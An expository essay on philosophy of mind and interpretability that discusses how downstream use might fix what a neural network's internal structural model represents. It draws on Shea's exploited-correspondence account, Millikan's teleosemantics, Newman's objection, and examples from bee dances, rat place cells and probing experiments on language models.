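# How downstream use could fix what a neural network's internal model represents

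## Why matching structure leaves the target open

An internal structural model is a set of states inside a system, such as a brain or an artificial neural network, whose relations to one another match the relations among other things, like places, dates, or members of a family. Philosophers of mind use the idea to explain how a state inside a head could be about something outside it. Neural network researchers use it too, because they keep finding such matches in trained networks. But one internal pattern matches many things equally well, so the match alone does not determine what the pattern is a model of.

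On a street map, points correspond to places, and distances between points correspond to distances on the ground. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of two points 6.5 cm apart, which represent that Cardiff lies 65 km east of Swansea. Different maps preserve different relations. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, points out that a topographic map preserves distances and changes of altitude, while the London Underground map preserves only how the stations connect and which line they are on. Readers of either map can usually check the key to see which marks matter.

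A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are mostly right. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual way to picture a layer's activations as a space. Each of the layer's *n* units has its own axis, so the whole pattern of activation at one moment is a single point in an *n*-dimensional space. Points can be nearer to or further from one another, like places on a map. In language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, words with similar meanings tend to produce nearby points.

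Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied an especially tidy example in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model template sentences that each named a day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and averaged the activations for each day. The shortest closed tour through the seven averages visits them in calendar order. Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the stretches of the circle between the averages encode anything, so the averages seem to act as seven separate states.

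Those seven points are vehicles, which are internal states (here, patterns of activation) that may carry content. The target of a model is the thing or domain the model is about, in this case presumably the days of the week. Downstream processing is the computation that takes the vehicles as input and leads to the system's output. For a point in an early layer of Llama, this is whatever the later layers do with it.

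Shea's definition makes the talk of matching exact. Let V be a relation among the vehicles and H a relation among some other things. A structural correspondence holds between V and H if there is a function f that maps the vehicles onto the things in such a way that, for every pair of vehicles,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

In the weekday case, f maps each point to a day, V is "next to each other on the tour", and H is "directly before or after in the week". The two relations need not resemble each other, just as proximity in activation space is nothing like succession in time. Isomorphisms and homomorphisms both preserve the relation, but an isomorphism pairs the two sides one to one, while a homomorphism can map several vehicles to the same thing. Shea uses the looser notion, homomorphism, because a system may have more than one state for a single item.

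### A ring of four

Suppose a network has four internal states, a, b, c and d, that form a ring: a is next to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a. Four rooms, North, East, South and West, open off a corridor that forms a square, and each room is next to two others. If adjacency is the only relation to preserve, there are eight ways to match each state to a different room.

| Mapping | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
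| 1 | North | East | South | West |
| 2 | East | South | West | North |
| 3 | South | West | North | East |
| 4 | West | North | East | South |
| 5 | North | West | South | East |
| 6 | East | North | West | South |
| 7 | South | East | North | West |
| 8 | West | South | East | North |

Eight of the 24 ways to pair four states with four rooms keep neighbouring states in neighbouring rooms. State a can go to any of the four rooms, and b can then go to either room next to a's, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 choices. After that, c must go opposite a, and d takes the remaining room. The other 16 pairings all put some neighbouring states in opposite rooms.

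The eight mappings come from the symmetry of the ring. An automorphism is a relabelling of a structure's elements that leaves all its relations unchanged, such as turning the ring of rooms by a quarter or flipping it over. Following a one-to-one mapping that preserves adjacency with an automorphism of the rooms gives a mapping that also preserves adjacency, and every other one-to-one mapping that does so arises in this way. A ring of *n* elements has 2*n* automorphisms if *n* is at least three, so the seven weekday points match the seven days in 14 ways if only adjacency counts.

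Richer structure reduces the number of possible mappings. If the states also have a direction, so that "next clockwise" among the states has to match "next clockwise" among the rooms, four mappings remain. Marking one state and one room as special as well leaves only one. But this only helps determine which state goes with which room, and doesn't show that the target is rooms. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, also uses a ring of four, a society in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and the other two pairs have never met. The four internal states match that society exactly as well as they match the corridor, and they also match the four seasons.

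If state a occurs whenever the system's inputs come from the North room, that is often a good reason to think a stands for the North room. But this reason relies on correlation, and it assumes that matching structure was not enough to settle what a represents.

### When any relation counts

In the example, the relation among the states was given in advance. Without that requirement, matching structure leaves the target far more open. Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the external world. He argued that any collection of things can be organised to have any given structure, provided there are the right number of them. Learning that *some* relation gives a collection a certain structure therefore tells us only how many members the collection has.

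Shea shows how to construct such a match. We can pair the macaques in a troop with the same number of internal states however we like, then define V as the relation that holds between two states whenever the first one's macaque outranks the second one's. V is a relation in the thin sense that any set of ordered pairs is one, and it matches the troop's dominance hierarchy by construction. The same method makes all 24 pairings of states with rooms structural correspondences, each for its own V. Shea also notes that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India drew any maps.

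Newman argued that banning contrived relations would not solve the problem. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the objects it does, and showed that banning such relations excludes very little. Suppose four events are called a, α, β and γ. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is not fictitious in his sense, yet it links a to each of the other three and so imposes a new structure on the four. He also argued that we could not require the relations to be *important*, because on Russell's theory we know nothing about relations in the unperceived world except which things they connect, and so have no basis for ranking them. That last step does not carry over to neural networks, because we know a good deal about the relations among a network's activations, including, at least in principle, which of them affect later layers.

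Isaac thinks the triviality worry is confused, because a claim of isomorphism means something only relative to relations specified beforehand. Nobody would accept that the fractions have the same order as the whole numbers just because one can invent a new ordering of the fractions that matches. This seems right as a reply to the pebbles example, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the eight mappings, where the relation *was* specified beforehand. And for a trained network, somebody still has to say which relations among the activations count, and why.

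Williams observes that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another that better explains the system's behaviour. In a language model, the weekday ring fits the days themselves, but it may equally fit the pattern in which the *words* for the days appear in text, which is all such a model encounters in training. Both matches could be exact, and an observer with only the geometry could not choose between them.

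### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two basic tools for going beyond the geometry. The first is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Researchers collect activations for many inputs whose property is known, fit a simple, usually linear, function to them, and test it on held-out inputs. Simplicity matters because, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, finding a "world model" in the activations is trivial if any function is allowed, and a sufficiently complicated function would tell us little about the network.

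Even a simple probe shows only that the information can be decoded. In the best-known example, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found a "map" in the language model Llama-2. A linear probe could predict latitude and longitude from its activations for place names with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 (1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average). Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same analysis on static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers recording which words tend to appear together in a large body of text. The probe still reached 0.50 to 0.59 on the same dataset of 39,585 places, with no network processing the place names. This shows that rough coordinates can be decoded from word associations alone, though Llama-2's map is considerably more accurate than this result can explain. Li and colleagues also raise the possibility that a layer's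 activations divide into two parts, one containing a good model of the world and the other supplying the input to everything downstream.

Finding out whether a state matters requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation made to see what changes downstream. Li and colleagues cite an early case in which a single unit of a network trained on Amazon reviews tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at zero made the network generate negative text, and fixing it at one made the text positive.

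A more discriminating kind of intervention copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, did this with family trees. The model processed "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" in one run and "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona" in another. The experimenters then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the corresponding "Eve" and asked questions about the result.

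If the model stores a relationship as a tag on the person, Eve's activations should bring the tag "has mother Daisy" with them. If it stores a name in a slot within an abstract family tree, Eve should take Beth's place and acquire Alice as her mother. The answers favoured the slot hypothesis, with the model naming Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as both Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter. Qin and colleagues saw similar patterns in every model they tested that could do the underlying task. A probe that recovered the name "Eve" from the copied activations would have been compatible with either hypothesis.

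### The appeal to use

Interventions can also show that a model doesn't use a conspicuous structure for a task it seems suited to. Llama-3.1-8B has a circle for the months as well as one for the weekdays. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) copied activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. They concluded that the model works out six months after August by adding six and eight to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving round the circle.

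A structural match can be exact even if the system makes no use of it, so one natural response is to make use part of what it takes to represent. Shea argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that an isomorphism must be used, and therefore usable, before it can help to fix content, and his later book develops the idea in detail. Williams reports broad agreement on the general form of this idea among philosophers who take structural correspondence seriously. The system has a task, the outcome depends on a component that matches the structure of something relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the match is. The standard example is the rat's place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations and appear to help the animal plan its routes.

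In the ring of four, the proposal can be applied to a robot that has to return to a charger in the North room. A later stage of its network turns the current state and the goal state into a direction of travel, and the robot gets home reliably. Pairing state a with the North room may explain every successful trip, whereas pairing it with the West room would imply that the robot heads for the wrong door. On this proposal, the target is then the rooms under the first pairing, because the later computation relies on that match to succeed.

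## Accounts that start from the consumer of a representation

The robot gets home because a later stage of its network turns internal states into directions of travel. Philosophers call such a stage a consumer, meaning a part of a system that uses a representation to do its own job. Ruth Millikan developed the best-known theory in which the consumer helps to fix a representation's content, or what it represents. She set it out in her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and her article "Biosemantics" (1989). Her theory belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories in which content depends on biological functions.

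On Millikan's view, the function of an item is something its ancestors did that helps to explain why such items exist now. The function of hearts is to pump blood because past hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and breed. An item can have a function it rarely performs. Most sperm never get near an egg, as Millikan (1995) notes in *A Bet With Peacocke*, but this doesn't change what a sperm's tail is for.

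### How use fixes content

Millikan's theory starts with two cooperating mechanisms. A producer makes a sign, which may be a signal between animals or a state inside one animal, and a consumer responds to it with some behaviour. The consumer only has to react differently to different signs and does not have to interpret them.

Millikan then considers the past occasions on which these reactions helped the animals' ancestors to survive and reproduce. Any single success has countless correct explanations. She wants one that explains most of the successes in the same way, and she calls it the Normal explanation, with a capital N because what is Normal in this sense may be rare. This explanation includes some condition in the world that stood in a constant relation to the sign. That condition is the sign's content, and the constant relation is the mapping rule for the whole system of signs. If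 s is a sign, B(s) the behaviour it prompts and m the mapping rule, then m(s) is the condition that explains, in the same way for every s, why B(s) led to survival and reproduction.

The producer's function is to make signs that fit the rule to which the consumer has adapted, and at some time in the past it must have had a systematic way of doing so. It need not succeed often. If a sign s occurs when the condition m(s) is absent, the sign is false, because the rule comes from the system's history and doesn't change with the latest case.

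### The honeybee dance

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The angle of the dance to the vertical varies with the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and the time the bee spends waggling varies with the distance. The bees that watch fly the corresponding distance in the corresponding direction and start to search. In an example from Shea's 2018 book, two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. Ancestral bees that reacted this way did well when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance represents nectar at that spot.

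The reaction of the watching bees excludes other mappings that fit the structure equally well. One such mapping swaps left and right, so that a dance 30 degrees to the right of vertical maps to nectar 30 degrees to the left of the sun. Like flipping the ring of rooms, this swap is an automorphism, and the mapping preserves the size of the angle between any two dances. But the bees that see this dance fly to the right, and nectar on the left would not explain why their ancestors found food.

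Millikan imagines bees that find nectar by luck because they come across some on the way to the indicated spot, a strong wind blows them off course to a good place, or the owner of a trap catches them and carries them to one. Each circumstance would make the flight a success, but the dance represents none of them, even if a few ancestors did get lucky in this way. The explanation that covers most past successes begins with nectar at the place to which the mapping rule leads.

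A successful flight requires more than nectar, though. It also needs moderate weather, a sun that is not in eclipse, and a route free of bee-eaters. Millikan denies that the dance represents any of these conditions, because dancers cannot vary their dances with them and watchers cannot use such variation. The content also can't be as general as "something that helps the hive survive". Shea explains that, for Millikan, content depends on the behaviour specific to each sign, whereas all the dances contribute to the hive's survival.

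Strictly speaking, each bee dance has two contents, where the nectar is and where the watching bees are to go. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, therefore counts bee dances among the signals that describe and direct at once.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke raised a more difficult problem about beliefs. A belief can affect a person's fortunes only through those of its consequences that have some impact on that person, so the belief might represent only that those consequences hold. Millikan replies with an imaginary bet. Peacocke believes that all Londoners are under seven feet tall, and she bets him a million pounds that an advertisement in the London *Times* will turn up a taller one. He could win because his belief is true or because every Londoner over seven feet is in jail, but such beliefs have not normally helped people in the second way. Also, no belief-forming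 mechanism could vary its beliefs according to which of their consequences will one day matter to the believer, so a mapping rule that required this could not explain how producers and consumers worked together in the past.

This seems a good reply, but it depends on what the producer can do. In Millikan's theory, the consumer's reactions do not fix the content by themselves, although people often describe the theory as consumer-based.

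### What is left for structure to do

Millikan gives structural matching a prominent place in her theory. In her 1984 book, she requires transformations of a sign to correspond one to one to transformations of what it maps. If a bee turns its dance by ten degrees, the location it indicates turns by ten degrees around the hive. She later argued that purpose explains only how representations can be false, and that how they can be about anything is explained by a more basic relation, which in her theory is a kind of isomorphism. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that isomorphism is too easy to find to explain this, which is essentially Newman's point against Russell.

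Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, defends the theory by arguing that it never needed isomorphism to play this role. Ancestral bees succeeded because of a natural relation between dances and places, in which a dance at an angle θ to the vertical went with nectar at an angle θ to the sun. Considered as a mathematical object, the isomorphism exists whatever the bees do, as do innumerable others, so its existence does not explain their success. The explanation of past success then determines which isomorphism gives the contents. On this reading, isomorphism follows from Millikan's theory rather than being one of its ingredients.

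Shea compares two codes for distance to show how little the structure matters. The numbers are invented. Real honeybees waggle for longer when the food is further away.

| Number of waggles | Regular code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

In the regular code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The scrambled code assigns the same five distances to the waggle counts in no particular order. If watching bees had always reacted according to the scrambled code, and dancers had conformed to it often enough to be worth following, the system would have contributed to survival in the same way, and the dances would have had the scrambled distances as their contents. Millikan accepts this consequence, and in *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) she allows the functions that define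 an isomorphism to be arbitrarily bizarre.

Shea answers the objection that isomorphisms are too easy to find. Matches are everywhere, so the objection would defeat a theory on which a match is enough for content. But in Millikan's theory, the history of the consumer's reactions determines which match matters, and a system has only one such history.

This answer gives matching structure no role in determining the target. In the ring of four, it no longer matters whether a mapping preserves adjacency. Suppose the robot's later stage treats a as North, b as South, c as East and d as West. This pairing puts neighbouring states, such as a and b, in opposite rooms. But if the earlier layers produce each state in the room that the later stage treats it as, the robot gets home just as reliably, and a consumer theory assigns the states those rooms. The theory reduces the possible pairings to one,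 but it would do so even if the states had no interesting structure.

Regularity is still useful, because it extends a code to new cases. Under the regular code, a dance of six waggles would stand for nectar 50 metres away even if no bee had ever performed one, while the scrambled list has no entry for six. Shea's own example is a dance at 84 degrees to the vertical, which by chance no ancestor performed. That dance would still have content if a single mechanism turns angles into directions and natural selection favoured that mechanism for how it works in general.

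Millikan uses the example of calluses to argue that new items can have functions. Of two identical twins, one plays the violin and grows calluses on the left fingertips, while the other plays the clarinet and grows one on the right thumb. Each callus has the function of protecting the skin beneath it, even if no ancestor had a callus in exactly the same place. In the same way, a new bee dance can have the function of sending bees to the place that corresponds to it.

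Mistakes also do less harm under a regular code. A bee that counts three waggles when there were four flies 75 metres instead of 100, which is 25 metres short. Under the scrambled code, it flies 150 metres instead of 60 and overshoots by 90.

In his 2018 book, Shea adopts Godfrey-Smith's term "organization" for this kind of regularity across a system of signs. He distinguishes it from structural representation, in which a relation between representations itself represents a relation between things. On the standard description of bee behaviour, a watching bee takes one dance as input and flies where that dance directs it, without comparing it with any other dance. Shea concludes that bees rely on the correlation between each dance and a location, and do not exploit the structural correspondence between the dances and the locations. His conclusion depends on the standard description. If bees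 that had watched two dances used the angle between them to decide where to go, the relation between the dances would affect behaviour, and the bees might then be exploiting the structural correspondence.

Someone who measures several routes on a map of Oxford and takes the shortest uses relations between points on the map, and needs those relations to match distances in the city. Shea thinks a structural correspondence can help fix content in such cases, provided it links natural relations that the user can detect to things that matter for the user's success. A consumer theory can therefore assign contents to the seven weekday points in Llama without giving any role to the ring they form. If later layers have a separate learned response to each point, they don't use the relations between points, just as bees don't use the relations between dances.

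### What counts as a consumer inside a network

The producer and consumer of a representation are much harder to tell apart in a brain than in a hive, where they are different bees and the dance between them can be observed. Shea points out that behaviour usually depends on several interacting representations, and that there need not be an identifiable subsystem that takes them all as input and produces the behaviour as output. Connections in the brain run forwards, backwards and sideways, and some bypass whole levels of processing.

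Place cells in rats show why it can be difficult to identify a representation's consumer. While a rat is resting, these cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes. Shea remarks that the activity of a single place cell then has no straightforward consumer. It has to interact with the activity of many other place cells, and the result combines with information about the rat's current location before it affects what the rat does.

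Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, raise the same problem. Each layer reads from a running total of activations and adds its own output to it. Every later layer can therefore read what an early layer writes while processing the word "Monday", and a mechanism called attention makes it available when the model processes later words too. Many components may read it, with different effects, and most of them write their results back into the same total.

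One could treat each layer as the consumer of the layer before it, but a middle layer's output is just another set of activations. Judging whether that output is a success requires knowing what those activations are supposed to represent, which would depend on the next layer. Shea doubts that such an account can avoid circularity, though he does not consider the problem decisive.

Treating everything downstream of a state as its consumer can break the circle, because downstream processing ends in an output that can be right or wrong by a standard set by training or design. The consumer is then easy to find, but identifying it doesn't help much in working out what a particular state represents, because all the states in a layer share the same consumer and most outputs depend on many states at once. When someone asks Llama which month comes six months after August, the answer depends on both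 its state for August and its state for six. Neither state determines an output by itself, whereas a bee dance is enough to send bees to a particular place.

David Papineau designed his version of teleosemantics for such cases. Roughly, the content of a belief is the condition under which the behaviour it prompts would satisfy the person's desires. In Shea's illustration, an electronic sound causes an internal state that leads someone to open their inbox. Given their desire to read messages, the state represents that a new email has arrived. The calendar states could get their contents in a similar way. When the month is August, the right answer is February if the other state stands for six, and September if it stands for one.

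This works only if something fixes what the other state stands for. If we shift every starting month forward by one and reduce every number by one, each sum comes out the same. Five months after September is February, just as six months after August is. Correct answers to these questions therefore don't favour the usual contents over the shifted ones. The obvious way to exclude the shifted contents is to look at which words in the input produce the states, but then the account relies on the producer again, as in Millikan's reply to Peacocke.

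Millikan's requirement that producer and consumer cooperate fits neural networks rather well, because training adjusts the early and late layers together, so each comes to depend on what the other does. The requirement also helps explain why a successful probe is weak evidence about content. A probe is a consumer that researchers attach after training. The network's states did not develop to serve it, so on Millikan's theory the probe's success does not help determine what they represent.

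Wu's *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for downstream use. For a state to be the kind of representation that interests Wu, operations on it must be sensitive to what it is about and not merely to its position in a statistical space. If this standard concerns what a mechanism detects, it is hard to see how any mechanism could meet it. Later layers can react only to activations, just as bees watching a dance can react only to its angle and duration, since the nectar is hundreds of metres away. The difference between using a state's content and using only its position therefore has to lie in what explains why the reaction succeeds.

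Wu also argues that teleosemantics cannot explain how a system first came to have representations, because it applies only to systems whose states already guide behaviour in the right way. Wu accepts that this is not an objection to the theory as an account of what fixes content, but thinks it is unclear whether language models have come to have representations. Before applying the theory to a particular activation, researchers would therefore have to show that later computation uses it.

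Other recent work applies consumer theories to the claim that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality. Minyoung Huh and colleagues made this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They measured whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in another, and found more agreement as models became larger and more capable, even between models that handle different kinds of data. Landau and Keren object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that such agreement cannot show what the activations represent. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches, and that correcting for this removed much of the reported agreement but left some local agreement.

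The objection would stand even if the agreement were perfect. Two networks could have identical rings of weekday states, but one could use its ring to answer calendar questions while the other used it only to predict which words tend to follow each day's name. A consumer theory could assign different contents to the two rings, and comparing their geometry would not reveal the difference.

Landau and Keren recommend mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through the causal roles of its parts, as a way to find out how a model uses its states. This can show which components read an activation and how they affect the output, but it leaves open which of them, if any, is *the* consumer. Landau and Keren attribute an emphasis on downstream consumers to Shea, but this describes Millikan better. Shea counts it as an advantage of his theory that it does not need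 a consumer to fix content. Downstream processing still matters on his account, but he looks for a relation among the vehicles that this processing is sensitive to and whose match with the world helps explain how the whole system performs its task.

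## The conditions for an exploited correspondence

Shea first identifies the structural correspondences that a system is in a position to use, which he calls exploitable, and then explains what it takes for the system to use one of them. The full definitions come from his 2018 book.

### What makes a match usable

A structural correspondence links a relation V on a system's vehicles to a relation H on some other things. It is exploitable if it meets two conditions:

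1. Processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V.
2. H and the things it relates are of significance to the system.

Downstream processing is sensitive to the relation V if it responds differently depending on whether V holds between two vehicles. The sensitivity is systematic if V makes the same kind of difference wherever it holds. For example, a route planner might treat the activation of one state by another as a single step of a journey, whichever two states are involved. If V comes in degrees, its effects must vary with the degree in an orderly way, so that gaps of one, two and three milliseconds between the firing of two neurons have suitably related effects. Shea suggests that V might have to figure in the scientific laws that describe how the system works. He leaves the details open, on the grounds that all the sciences need some notion of systematic sensitivity.

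This condition excludes correspondences based on the colour of neurons. One could map differences in colour between cells in a rat's brain onto differences between places, but the brain's processing does not respond to a cell's colour. The position of cells is a less obvious case. In the primary visual cortex, neurons that respond to neighbouring parts of the retina lie near each other, so the tissue contains a map of the retina. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this layout matters, and Shea points out that a central issue is whether later processing is sensitive to where the neurons lie.

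Significance depends on the system's task functions, which are the outcomes that it produces robustly and that it has the function of producing because of selection, learning, survival or design. Newman thought that nobody could rank relations in the unperceived world by importance, but Shea only needs to rank them by their importance to one system's tasks. For a rat that has to get back to food, distance matters more than the dominance hierarchy of a troop of macaques, which is irrelevant to the task.

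Shea's paper on Millikan suggested that a correspondence is exploitable when the relations on both sides, among the vehicles and in the world, are natural, because such codes are easier to crack. The book instead requires that processing respond to the relation among the vehicles and that the relation in the world bear on success. Natural properties still tend to meet the second condition better, because contrived ones rarely explain why anything succeeded.

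Few matches meet both conditions. The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade could be matched to places in India, but nobody could have used them to find a route across the country. The Survey of India's maps met both conditions because distance on the page, which people readily detect, matched distance on the ground, which mattered to the colonial government.

A system can also acquire exploitable matches by learning. To a small child, the words "one", "two" and "three" are sounds in no particular order. Once the child has learned them by rote, each word tends to bring the next to mind, and this relation matches the order of the numbers. Shea counts the match as exploitable only from then on, because his definition requires that the system already be sensitive to the relation.

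### From usable to used

A system might not use an exploitable correspondence, so Shea adds a further condition. The vehicles and V must carry out an algorithm by which the system performs its task functions, and instances of the correspondence must play an unmediated role in explaining how it does so. An instance is a case in which V holds between two vehicles and H holds between the things they map to.

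The word "unmediated" excludes matches that explain the system's success only through another match. Suppose one match relates the vehicles to the things that matter for the task, and another relates them to features that tend to accompany those things. The second match may help to predict when the system will succeed, but only because of the first.

If a correspondence between V and H meets all these conditions, then

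V(vᵢ, vⱼ) represents the condition H(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the things to which vᵢ and vⱼ map. If V holds between two vehicles on some occasion but H does not hold between the corresponding things, the system misrepresents them. These conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary. In Shea's theory, a state can also get its content from a correlation that plays a similar unmediated role, as bee dances do.

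### Route planning in the rat

In a square arena, one place cell in a rat's hippocampus might fire only in the top right corner and another only halfway down the left side. The cells' arrangement in the brain doesn't match the arrangement of the places they respond to. Each cell is useful on its own because it correlates with a location. For instance, a rat could learn to pull a lever whenever the top-right cell fires, without using any relation between that cell and the others.

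Shea is interested in the relation of co-activation between cells. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, probably because they have fired in close succession while the rat explored. While the rat rests or sleeps, the cells fire in sequences that do not depend on its current location. Some of these sequences correspond to routes the rat has taken, and others to a route it is about to take. The upcoming routes tend to lead to places where the rat has found food or seen someone put it.

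Shea thinks the evidence suggests that rats plan with these sequences, and he assumes for the example that they choose the route whose sequence takes the least time. In a small case with invented numbers, a rat at S can reach food at T through P or Q.

| Route | Delays between successive cells | Total delay | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to P to T | 10 ms, 30 ms | 40 ms | 5 + 16 = 21 cm |
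| S to Q to T | 20 ms, 30 ms | 50 ms | 10 + 16 = 26 cm |

The rat picks the route through P because its sequence is shorter. This is a good choice because longer delays go with longer distances. If someone shuffled the delays among the pairs of cells, the same procedure would still pick the shortest sequence, but often the wrong route. The match between delay and distance therefore helps explain why the rat takes efficient routes from many starting points, and why it learned to go to T. Shea concludes that co-activation represents closeness in space.

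In most of the models Shea cites, activity spreads outwards from the cell for the goal across all the connected cells at once, so the brain need not try one route after another. This doesn't affect his conclusion as long as the search depends on co-activation. If rats in fact chose their routes in some other way and the sequences were a by-product, the match would still exist but would not give the cells this content.

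If the delays matched differences in light intensity between locations even more closely than they match distances, the shortest sequence would correspond to the route with the smallest total change in brightness. Taking that route would help the rat reach food quickly only if changes in brightness correlated with distance, so the explanation based on light is mediated. The rat learned the behaviour because it reached food, and Shea concludes that distance is the better candidate for the target even though it fits less well. By the same reasoning, light could be the target for an animal whose task was to avoid changes in brightness.

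### How individual states get their targets

In the rat, each cell's correlation with a location determines which place it represents, while co-activation between cells represents how near those places are to one another. Shea thinks that relations such as co-activation can sometimes also determine which place is represented. An unlabelled dot on a map can stand for a particular spot because of its position relative to London and the other marks. Similarly, if a new cell joined the network of co-activation without responding to any location when the rat moved about, it would still represent a location because of its relations to the other cells.

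This works because the other cells already have their places. In the ring of four, structure could not place all the states at once. Suppose the robot plans by counting steps round the ring. Shifting the pairing of states with rooms by a quarter turn leaves every count the same. The original pairing is favoured because state a occurs in the North room and the robot sets off in the right direction from there. Shea says that the need for correlation and structure to converge is an important source of determinacy in such cases.

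Shea agrees that most exploited structural correspondences also carry correlational information, but he argues that they need not, so one of his two routes to content can occur without the other. Rats learn which cells to link, for example, so a link between two cells makes it more likely that their locations are close together. A hypothetical case shows how a structure could be exploited without carrying such information. Neural activity can settle by itself into a repeating cycle, and a cycle of ten states could match ten stages in the life of a perennial plant purely by chance. If an animal came to work out the time between the plant's stages from the much shorter times between the neural states, it would be exploiting a match that carried no information about plants.

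Processing can also use a relation between states that doesn't represent a relation between their targets. When someone looks at an object, their eyes turn further inward the closer it is. In Shea's simplified example, one firing rate tracks the angle of the left eye, another tracks the angle of the right, and the brain uses the difference between the rates to guide reaching. That difference represents the object's distance rather than a relation between the two eye angles, so it is not a structural representation.

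### Matches that a system does and does not use

Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are usually higher than snakes. We can define a relation V that holds between the eagle call and each of the others, and between the leopard call and the snake call. V then exactly matches the relation "usually higher up than" among the predators. But a vervet that hears the leopard call responds to the sound of that call, without comparing it with the others. The monkey doesn't use the match because nothing in it is sensitive to V, even though a predator's height may well matter to it.

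In Shea's example, a teacher colours students' names on a list according to their test scores, from blue for the lowest to red for the highest. Looking up one student uses only the correlation between colour and score, but using the colours to pair students with very different scores uses relations between the colours. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, similarly distinguishes using the vehicles from using the relations between them.

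Organised codes like the bees' are easy to mistake for structural representations. Shea (2023) gives another example in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*: neurons whose firing rates stand for numbers of items, with similar rates for similar numbers. In the 2018 book, Shea says that the parts of a structural representation work together to guide behaviour on a single occasion, as successive place cells do when a rat plans one trip.

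A driverless car described by the philosopher Robert Cummins illustrates the difference. The car finds its way along a winding track using a card with a slit in it. A pin sits in the slit and steers the wheels, so the car turns to whichever side of centre the slit is on. Cogs on the rear axle pull the card through the car as it moves, so the pin reaches each bend in the slit when the car reaches the matching bend in the track.

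The car does not detect its position as it moves, so the pin has to start at the point on the card that corresponds to the car's position on the track. As the car rolls forward, the cogs move the card by a corresponding distance, and the sideways position of the slit at the new point sets the wheels. Shea finds two correlations here, one between the pin's initial position and the car's, and another between the turning of the cogs and the distance the car travels. The car also exploits a structural correspondence, because distances along the card match distances along the track. To give the car a task function, he supposes that someone designed it to reach the end of the track and that it can do so from various starting points.

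Now suppose the car constantly detected its location and moved the pin to the corresponding point on the card. The card would match the track as well as before, and the car would take the same bends. But according to Shea, the car would no longer exploit the structural correspondence. Each pin position would only have to correspond to the right location, and the car would not need to work out its new position from its old one. Nobody could tell from the card alone whether the car exploited the structural correspondence.

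It is harder to show that a brain uses a match. Neuroscientists can treat the firing rates of many neurons as a point in a space, as researchers do with the activations of an artificial network, and similar objects often produce nearby points. Shea warns that this doesn't imply that the brain uses the distances between these points. But he thinks people probably do use them when they judge how similar two objects are, because Charest and colleagues found that differences between people's judgements correlate with differences between their neural spaces. This evidence is suggestive, but some other process could be responsible for both sets of differences.

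Quentin Huys and colleagues trained people to move between six boxes by pressing left or right, with each move winning or losing money. The participants never saw the layout. From one box, the best sequence of three moves earned 50 pence overall but began with a loss of 70 pence, and participants tended not to consider what came after that loss. This mistake suggests that they were searching through sequences of moves in advance. Shea supposes that they do this with brain states that activate one another in an order that matches the layout. The neural details are not known, so he offers the case only as an account of how structure could be used.

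### Relations that the reader creates

The psychologist Randy Gallistel, whose theory partly inspired Shea's, held that a brain process represents some aspect of the environment if the two are isomorphic and the animal uses operations on the process to solve problems about that aspect. He also required the isomorphism to be rich, with many operations on each side. But he allowed indirect isomorphisms, in which an interpretive code creates the match. For example, written numerals can represent masses even though the marks have no physical order.

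Shea thinks that this is far too permissive, because it would cover a reader that worked like a look-up table, with a separate stored reaction to each symbol. In the scrambled bee code, for example, we can define the relation "prompts a longer flight than" between dances. If the dances are accurate, this relation matches "is further away than" among the places with nectar, but the match consists only of the bees' reactions. Any reader with a suitable reaction to each symbol would have a match of this kind, so the relations would again be made to order, like the one copied from the macaques' hierarchy.

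He therefore requires the relation V to exist independently of how downstream processing reacts to the vehicles. This is compatible with the sensitivity condition, because downstream processing can determine whether a relation is exploitable without constituting the relation. If a rat's brain stopped responding to co-activation, the cells could still activate one another, but the match with distance would no longer be exploitable.

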